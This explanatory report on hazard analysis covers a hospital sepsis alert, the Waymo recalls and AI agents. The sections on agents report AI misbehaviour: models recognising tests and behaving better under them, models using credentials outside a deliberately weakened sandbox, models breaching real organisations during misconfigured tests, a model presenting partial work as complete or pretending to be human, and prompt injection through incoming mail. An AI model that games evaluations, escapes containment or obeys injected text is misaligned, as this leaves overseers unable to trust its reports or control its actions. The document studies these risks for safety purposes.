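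The better argument for the stricter threshold is that nurses may stop responding to an alert that is usually false. The present threshold flags 240 septic patients and the stricter one flags 210. If nurses responded to every alert at the stricter threshold, they would have to ignore more than one in eight alerts at the present threshold before they examined fewer septic patients there. The hospital can measure how often nurses respond during the pilot, and should wait for that result before choosing a threshold. The calculation assumes that nurses ignore correct and false alerts equally often, but experienced nurses may mostly ignore the false ones, which would favour the present threshold.

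### Flooded roads

Public records rarely show what happened after a company chose a remedy. The three safety recalls that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed since December 2025 are an exception. Waymo has also kept moving its cars into new settings. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, had reached San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by 2024, and began driving on California freeways in November 2025. The recall filings don't describe what Waymo analysed before each launch, so they can't show whether it had overlooked the hazards behind the recalls or had identified them and judged them unlikely.

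*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with NHTSA, describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. This happened in San Antonio, and the flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Better sensors alone would not have prevented the accident, because the car had detected the water and the fault lay in how the software responded.

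Waymo chose a restriction, which it applied on the same day to all 3,791 vehicles. It used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the cars' approved scope of operation, excluding more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA replied that the company would have to describe that remedy in an amended report.

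On 20 May, two weeks after the filing, a sudden downpour flooded Atlanta and an empty Waymo car got stuck. According to Waymo's account in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers could take effect. The water completely submerged several ordinary vehicles.

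*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) describes journalist Rachael Knudsen's ride in another Waymo car, which should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours. The car got stuck in a flooded church car park, then on a road it had entered at normal speed, and then under a bridge, where it took the lane with more water while cars in the other lane were getting through. Twice a customer service agent had to reverse it out. Waymo said that only one vehicle in the city needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed for a time.

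Restricting the cars based on weather forecasts can't protect them from water that arrives before the warning or doesn't come from the weather. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a burst water main and got no answer. The restriction was also narrower than the hazard, because Waymo's filing dealt with higher-speed roads, which don't include places such as a church car park.

Waymo had plenty of warning before floods stranded some of its cars in San Francisco on 18 November. It had followed the storm for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in touch with emergency managers, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Downtown received 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918. The mayor said at least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour while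 staff tried to move her car, which they eventually steered remotely into the right-hand lane. Waymo stopped its whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m.

Waymo knew that the storm was coming and kept some cars running, so missing information can't explain this failure as it might explain the one in Atlanta. Waymo still had to decide how bad a forecast has to be before it stops the service. It soon became more cautious and, with more storms on the way, paused the service at 4 a.m. on 23 November (*Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). This left people in the Bay Area without robotaxis at the start of Thanksgiving week.

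Much of the trouble in San Francisco came from cars that stopped and blocked the street. One obstructed a flooded junction beside a park, and another sat disabled near a freeway, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Stopping in shallow water is safer for the passenger than driving into deep water, but the stopped car may block an ambulance. The news reports don't establish whether Waymo's changes since April made the cars stop more readily. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a power cut in December 2025 had also left Waymo cars blocking junctions in the city. A hazard log would list the power cut and the flood as two causes of the same hazard, a stopped car blocking the street.

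### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway recall also began with a restriction, but the company then changed the software. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of freeway closures.

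On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned closures does little to stop a car from swerving between cones to avoid something else. Waymo's April measures addressed the cause it had found in Phoenix, but the same hazard then recurred in the Bay Area with at least partly different causes.

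Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it understood the root causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone, which reduces the harm if the other measures fail.

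On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

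Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), it also took its cars off freeways in its other markets while it evaluated their performance. The DMV's ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections, so the burden of proof now falls on Waymo.

Such a demonstration is difficult because the incidents came in clusters. Five cars went wrong on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three at a single closure in November. Every car runs the same software, so a site layout that causes one car to fail will probably cause the next to fail too. More than four months passed between the return to freeways and the November incidents, and the cars could have covered many miles without encountering another such layout. Tests of the new software should therefore be measured in construction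 sites, or different layouts, instead of miles. If cars pass 300 varied sites without entering one, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about one site in 100.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a car stopped for a school bus as obstructing it. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

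The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. The cars, streets and buses had not changed since the spring, but a change in one part of the software made another part dangerous. Someone who examined only the new prediction method could have found that it predicted well and still missed the hazard.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after a media report of one incident in Atlanta. A Waymo car had stopped at a side street, then driven around the front of a school bus, close to children who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that other incidents had very probably happened. This is a sensible way to treat an unknown likelihood, because one report from a large fleet with little outside monitoring suggests that there are more incidents.

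Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed new software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

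The Austin school district had instead asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, after recording 19 incidents since the start of the school year. NHTSA followed up with Waymo in an email of 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The restriction would have removed about eight hours of service on a school day but kept the cars away from most buses, whatever the cause of the problem. Waymo refused, according to the district's spokesperson (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Between the update and late January 2026, Waymo received at least four more violations.

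One event in January had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, within the hours the district had asked about, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

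Here, the software stopped the car correctly, but the person who was there to help gave it the wrong answer. That is one reason to put reliance on people last when choosing remedies. Removing the software's priority on keeping out of the bus's way couldn't have prevented this, because the person made the mistake. A guard might have helped, such as requiring two people to agree before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus can move. More cars would then wait behind parked buses with their lights off.

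On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

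The incident count is strong evidence that the fix didn't end the violations, but it isn't strong evidence that the fix had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly twelve months passed between the fix and the query, perhaps nine of them school months once the long holidays are excluded. If the fix had made no difference, about nine in eleven incidents would have come after it, whereas "most" could mean any share over half. The fleet has probably grown and more people may be watching for violations, which would also raise the later count.

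Waymo's figure has a similar weakness. Schools were on summer holiday for part of the time since March, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it. The useful figure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In January, Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, a fleet that behaved correctly 99.9% of the time would still commit three violations a week.

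The lack of collisions is reassuring, but this hazard still shouldn't rank low, because a child near a school can appear suddenly. On 23 January, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica. No school bus was involved, and the child reported minor injuries. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before the impact (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). NHTSA (2026) opened a separate inquiry.

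### Crash rates and individual hazards

Waymo often answers criticism by comparing its cars with human drivers, and the best independent evidence supports it. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 in four cities. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years.

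Chance can't explain such a large gap. With 64 crashes, the true rate is probably between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles. The comparison is weaker in another way, because researchers had to judge from crash reports which crashes a person would have reported to the police. But they would have to have wrongly excluded about 140 Waymo crashes for the rates to be equal, which seems unlikely.

The study provides much less evidence about the three recalls. It ended before the software release that caused the problem with school buses, and it covers no freeway driving, which accounts for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also counts only crashes, so a car that passes a school bus or drives through a construction zone without crashing leaves the crash rate unchanged. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) limits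 its findings to the vehicles studied in driverless operation. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Streetsblog USA (2026) that the study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses".

The average also hides differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and inconsistent reporting may explain part of the San Francisco result. Even so, the 68% average reduction may not hold in a fifth city.

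A low crash rate is a good reason to let the service continue while engineers work on a particular hazard, but they need to count incidents involving that hazard separately to know whether they have fixed it. Similarly, a sepsis alert could reduce deaths across Hospital B and still fail almost every patient who gets worse during a shift handover.

### Checking a remedy at Hospital B

Hospital B can start by repeating the case that revealed the hazard. If the bedside monitors now send readings automatically, an engineer can replay the night when the patient's blood pressure fell at 2 a.m. and see when the alert fires. This test is necessary but covers only the known cause, so the team should then test other ways the same hazard could arise, such as a monitor losing its connection or an alert arriving while the nurse in charge is off the ward.

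Checking a remedy also has to include looking for what it has made worse. Suppose the hospital repeats every unanswered alert on a second nurse's pager after 15 minutes. If nurses leave a third of the 1,210 alerts unanswered for that long, the pagers will go off about 400 more times a year, mostly for patients without sepsis. The hospital should ask the nurses carrying those pagers what work they had to interrupt to respond.

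The team should write down beforehand what result would count as failure, because people who have spent months on a remedy tend to find reasons to accept it. The entry in the hazard log might then read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with signs of sepsis waits more than 30 minutes for an examination |
| Causes found so far | Old readings; an alert that nobody reads at handover; too few nurses at night |
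| Remedies | Automatic readings; a repeated alert on a second pager; one more nurse at night |
| Evidence | Age of readings for two weeks; response times for 30 alerts; a rehearsal with 12 simulated patients |
| The remedies have failed if | More than 5% of readings are over an hour old, or any patient waits more than 30 minutes after an alert |
| Person responsible | The senior nurse for nights |

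Suppose all 30 response times in the pilot are under 30 minutes. By the rule of three, up to 10% of alerts could still take longer to answer. With 240 correct alerts a year, as many as 24 septic patients might wait too long, and the alert will miss another 60 even if its sensitivity is still 80%. These patients are part of the residual risk, which remains after the remedies are in place. Doctors and nurses may recognise many of them without help, as they do now, but only if they don't take the absence of an alert to mean that a patient is well.

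## General-purpose models and agents given new tools, users or permissions

Unlike the sepsis alert, which has one task and a short list of inputs, a general-purpose language model has no fixed task and accepts any text. People use the same model to draft contracts, fix software and ask about a headache. Engineers call the model an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a calendar or a web browser, and can take several steps by itself.

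Every earlier step is harder for general-purpose models and agents. A table of differences needs a list of attributes, but nobody can list everything users will ask for. A HAZOP compares each flow with its intended function, which for a chat window is little more than "a helpful answer". A test set covers a tiny share of the possible inputs. The setting also changes more often, because an administrator can give an agent access to another folder in a minute without buying or retraining anything. Each new tool adds combinations to check, since two tools together might do something that neither could do alone. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more.

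### An operational design domain for a general-purpose model

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. She argues that most audits examine a model's general properties without stating where it will be used, and that its risks are then impossible to assess because it has so many possible applications. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and Khlaaf would likewise assess a model's risks separately for each intended use.

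Each assessment describes the use under five headings. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represent some groups, so that it may miss cancers on non-white skin:

| Heading | What it covers | Entry for the skin cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as law or finance | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people who label training data | End user |
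| Vector | The part of the system through which the harm arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language and so on | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as money or equipment | Data |

The headings cover people whom a list of operating conditions would leave out. Another of her entries is about a worker who suffers lasting distress from labelling hateful text, a harm that no test of the finished model would detect.

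Khlaaf wants assessors to consider every heading and subheading and how they interact. Her list has eight kinds of user, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes 1,064 combinations for a single application even without the vector. A team will have to choose the combinations that seem important, and it could choose the wrong ones.

One objection is that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. If a clinic installs a chatbot to book appointments, patients will also tell it about their chest pain. Khlaaf argues that insisting on evaluating a model for every conceivable task first would be unproductive. That works for the clinic, which has a purpose in mind, but it helps a developer who sells to everyone much less. Even at the clinic, writing "appointments only" in a document doesn't stop patients from typing something else. As with the car in fog, the limit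 works only if something detects that the system has left its permitted conditions.

Some developers build such detectors. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's filters block a request in either field, an older model answers instead. This is a permissive operational design domain whose exclusions differ between users.

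Such a boundary is hard to place. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

### Describing an agent's context

It is easier to list what an agent can do than what people will ask of it, because an administrator can look up its tools and permissions. Suppose a company's assistant can search and summarise each employee's mail, and the company now wants it to answer mail as well. Six headings are enough for a first description:

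| | Reading only | Reading and sending |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search, summarise | Search, summarise, write, send |
| Permissions | Opens the employee's mailbox | Also sends mail in the employee's name |
| Reachable data | All mail and attachments, including mail from strangers | The same |
| Network boundary | Text appears only on the employee's screen | Text can go to any address in the world |
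| People affected | The employee | Also customers, suppliers and anyone the mail mentions |
| Actions that nobody can undo | None | Every mail that has left the company |

The administrator can fill in the first four rows from the settings. The last two need someone who knows the business.

The mailbox always contained confidential messages and messages from strangers, but neither mattered much while the output stayed on one screen. A team that looked only for differences would skip the third row of the table, because the reachable data haven't changed. The team therefore has to look for changes and also ask what each old entry makes possible in combination with each new one.

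### Four hazards of an assistant that sends mail

Reading the table this way yields at least four hazards:

1. **A mail to an outsider contains confidential information.** An employee asks for a reply to a customer, and the assistant draws on an internal discussion of that customer's debts.
2. **A stranger controls what the assistant sends.** The model receives the employee's request and the text of incoming mail in the same form, as words, and may treat a sentence in the mail as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
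3. **A customer holds a promise that nobody approved.** The assistant agrees to a refund or a delivery date because that is how such conversations usually end.
4. **An urgent message has a reply but no reader.** A customer writes that her new heater smells of burning. The assistant thanks her politely, and the employee, who sees no unanswered mail, never opens it.

The fourth is the easiest to overlook because the assistant did exactly what the company wanted. It resembles the sepsis alert that appears on a screen while the nurse is elsewhere.

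The company could run a silent trial in which the assistant writes replies for two weeks without sending them. If the company checks 3,000 drafts and finds no confidential information, then by the rule of three, up to one mail in 1,000 could still contain some. A company that sends 6,000 mails a day might therefore leak six times a day. The trial reveals even less about prompt injection, because an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to every employee at once. It can't reveal the fourth hazard, because employees still read and answer their own mail during the trial.

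An obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask before doing anything important. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for that model, Mowshowitz reports that the model scored 94% for seeking confirmation in general and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes communications. He worries that this may not carry over to situations the testers didn't know to look for. For example, a delivery date in a chatty email doesn't look like a high-stakes communication.

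A limit outside the model is more dependable. The mail server could hold every message to an outside address until the employee clicks "send", although someone who approves 60 drafts a day may soon stop reading them. It could also hold each message for ten minutes, so the employee could cancel a mistaken one, but only if she noticed it in time.

### Medical chatbots with and without the public

New users can change a system's performance as much as new tools can. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the medical chatbots mentioned earlier, which did well in the laboratory but badly with volunteers.

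Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, and people in the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

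The models did much better when they received the full scenario directly than when they had to get it from a participant:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants who used a model did worse still, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right response in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one, and were about as good at choosing a response.

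On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points because the model no longer named a relevant condition, and by at least another 34 because the participant didn't include it in the final answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly any better than chance at picking out the right ones. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

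Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The first used 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its human users succeeded. In the second, another language model played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios from real people.

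The participants were role-playing, and people who are really ill might be more careful or more frightened. The models date from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with current models, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will help real users.

The users' knowledge probably matters too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without one. The two trials differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to training alone. Still, a clinic that has tested a chatbot with its doctors has little evidence about what will happen when patients use it.

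Asking patients whether they liked the answers may not help much. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between three models' medical answers, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. The sample is tiny, but we would expect this result if people can't check the advice they receive. Watching people use the system is better and need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

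### When a model recognises a test

A general-purpose model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test scenarios often contain signs that they are artificial, such as invented companies and unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave. A model that has been trained on many descriptions of such tests, and rewarded for behaving well in them, may act more carefully when it notices these signs. Its test results may then not show how it would behave in deployment, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

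Some tests have already become useless because models recognise them. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three kinds of extreme scenario, including blackmail. The model had shown clear signs of recognising all three, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness that seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour.

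The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the most recent figures, which are higher. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity as well as its text, and a judge then scored each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

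A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at a rate r in the rest, testers will measure a rate m:

m = (1 − a) × r, so r = m ÷ (1 − a)

If *a* is 43% and the measured rate is 1%, the rate without recognition is about 1.8%. If *a* is 95%, it is 20%. So at the present level of 43%, the true rate would be less than double the measured rate, even if recognition suppressed all misbehaviour.

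That is reassuring only if the recognised tests otherwise resemble the rest. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary by hugobowne, puts the share of scenarios that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, recognised as tests at about 29%, and treats the other 71% as the more reliable signal. But the most extreme scenarios, where misbehaviour would do the most harm, are probably the easiest to recognise, so the remaining scenarios may be the mild ones.

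The post's main criticism is that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect before by altering a model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests. With Mythos Preview, this led to more cooperation with harmful requests but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to the same summary. An earlier experiment produced a moderate increase in misbehaviour, according to a passage Ivanov quotes in *igor ivanov's shortform*. These results are rough because altering a model's internal activity may change other things as well, but they do give the effect's direction and approximate size, which a company choosing an agent needs more than the 43% figure.

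Evaluation awareness also complicates good news. After the incidents described below, Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a program away from everything else. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving it. Three models have figures for both measures:

| | Test awareness shaped a choice | Model used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
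|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

The newest model suspects a test more often, but this may not fully explain why it stays inside the sandbox. In the table, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 recognise tests about equally often, yet one leaves the sandbox six times as often as the other. However, the two columns come from different tests, and awareness of being tested may follow a different pattern inside the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

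### Tests built from real usage

Building tests from what users actually do can make them harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5.5, using conversations that resembled its ordinary traffic. Mowshowitz reports that the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than before, but was much less likely to present partial work as complete or to invent tool results. OpenAI thought false positives in the scoring might explain the pattern and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replied that people should assume the worst until someone has investigated.

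These results are predictions that OpenAI can check by counting the same failures after release. They concern everyday problems common enough to count. A sample of ordinary traffic will contain few or no examples of a rare and dangerous request.

Past usage is also a poor guide to a new permission. The mail assistant's old records contain thousands of requests for summaries but none to send anything. The company could still test the new version on real mail by giving it a copy of last month's mailbox, asking for replies, and comparing them with what employees wrote. But employees will ask for different things once the assistant can send mail, so the company would also have to watch some of them use it.

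### Tests that reached real systems

Testers also make assumptions about the test environment. In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The testers presumably assumed that the models could reach only the practice targets. If that had been true, an agent that attacked everything in reach would have harmed nobody. As with Ariane 5, people relied on a limit that the new setting didn't impose. The error also matters for evaluation awareness, because a model that treats a real computer as part of an exercise may do real damage while following its instructions. That mistake can be as dangerous as taking a test for real use.

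The incidents changed Anthropic's view of its models as well as its tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

A test environment is also an operational context, and testers can describe it under the same six headings as the mail assistant. Someone should check each entry instead of copying it from the plan. For example, an engineer can confirm the network boundary by trying to reach a harmless outside address from inside the environment before any model runs there. The same precaution applies to the company's trial of its assistant, which isn't silent if the "send" function is switched off only in the model's instructions, because the model can still call it.

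### Safeguards set for a weaker model

Replacing the model inside an agent can also change the agent, even if its tools and permissions stay the same. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied this in AI companies that let agents change their own software. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop those changes in time to prevent serious harm.

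The analysis applied STPA, the method that examines commands and feedback, and two related methods to a generic company. One of the eight hazards it identified is that the safeguards don't match the abilities or independence of the model in use. This can happen suddenly, when engineers install a new model but the monitoring is still adjusted to the old one. It can also develop slowly, as managers grant exceptions to the rules on permissions, someone removes an alarm that has never caught anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the agent's output grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them weaken the controls, so a problem that gets past one control is more likely to get past the others too.

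Suppose the mail company requires approval for replies of more than 200 words, because the old model made its worst mistakes in long replies. The new model writes long replies well and can also follow a negotiation over several days. Its most expensive mistake might now be accepting a bad offer in a short reply, which wouldn't need approval.

Even a correct alarm can come too late. Carlucci and colleagues question whether the 30-minute monitoring delay they found in public documents is short enough for agents that act quickly. An assistant that sends an email every ten seconds would send 180 in that time. In the published documents, they also found someone who can widen an agent's use but no one who can narrow it, although the companies may have such a person internally.

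Their analysis relies on public documents, and they haven't confirmed that any of these problems occur in practice. They don't rank the hazards, and they say other analysts could reasonably have listed different ones. The mismatch between safeguards and model is still worth including in any agent's hazard log because it is easy to check. The company can record which model version each safeguard was tested with and compare it with the version now running.

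A company that gives an AI assistant a new permission, such as sending mail, should also find out which safeguards were active in the developer's tests. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Such a test shows how the model behaves by itself, but not how the product employees will use behaves. If the company builds its own assistant on the same model, some of those safeguards may be missing, and the developer's engineers won't know that the assistant can now send mail.

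## Deciding whether to launch, and when to repeat the analysis

Hospital B now has a hazard log, test results and a list of residual risks. Someone has to decide whether these justify launching the sepsis alert, and should set out the reasons so that others can check them.

### The safety case

A safety case has a main claim, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts safety cases with a compliance-based approach, in which people assume a technology is safe if it meets specific technical standards. The people who write a standard can't know about Hospital B's night shift, so a product can meet every standard and still be dangerous there.

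Suppose the hospital has bought bedside monitors and added a night nurse. Its main claim might be that the present version of the alert is acceptably safe on the wards with monitors. Three of the smaller claims could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption about Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| The score describes the patient's present state | Age of readings over two weeks | The monitors on every ward stay connected |
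| A nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes of an alert | 30 response times from the pilot; a rehearsal | The extra night nurse stays |
| Septic patients whom the alert misses get care at least as good as before | None yet | Staff don't take silence to mean that a patient is well |

The last column makes the case specific to one setting. A third hospital could copy the first two columns and they would look just as convincing, but its wards might not have the monitors or the nurse.

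The third claim has no evidence because a three-month pilot on one ward would include only seven or eight septic patients, and the alert would miss one or two of them. The hospital can still launch, but it should state that the claim is unresolved and how it will check the claim after launch.

Such gaps are easier to notice if the team writes the argument before it collects the evidence. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, warn that teams that gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, a bias they link to severe incidents in aviation. Writing about automated vehicles, they recommend starting the argument in the concept phase and revising it throughout the vehicle's life.

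### ARTICULATE PRO

Few published safety cases cover AI in a particular hospital. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes one from ARTICULATE PRO, a project that introduced the Paige Prostate Suite at three trusts (hospital organisations) in Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

The software analyses digital images of biopsy slides. One module classifies each slide as suspicious or not, marks the most suspicious point, and overlays a map of all the suspicious tissue. A second module grades any cancer on the Gleason scale, which doctors use when choosing a treatment.

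Regulators had already approved the product, but the approved uses differed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the first module only as a second check, after a pathologist had reached a diagnosis. The British and European approvals also let pathologists consult it while reading the slide, which is how the three trusts used it. Those approvals also covered the grading module, which the FDA had not approved.

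The team first drew two maps. The clinical map, which was the same at all three trusts, followed a biopsy from the patient through the laboratory, the software and the pathologist to the final diagnosis. The technical map showed how computers passed images and results to one another, and it differed at each trust. One trust connected the software to its laboratory information system, another connected it to its specimen tracking system, and the third exported images every day and uploaded them to the cloud.

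The published analysis covers one trust, which did not want the software to have access to patients' identities. Its computers therefore removed the identifying details from each image and matched the result to the patient afterwards. This created a new way for a result to end up with the wrong patient. The hospital's own IT specialists dealt with this by generating a unique link for each patient, which the pathologist uses to open the results. A hospital without such specialists might not have been able to fix the problem.

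The team then applied SHARD, the version of HAZOP used for MammoBot, to the clinical map and found eight hazards:

- The software misses cancer on a slide.
- It flags a slide that has no cancer.
- It flags the right slide but marks a harmless point on it.
- Its map covers too little tissue.
- Its map covers too much tissue.
- Its map covers only the wrong tissue.
- Its Gleason score differs from the pathologist's.
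- Its result arrives late.

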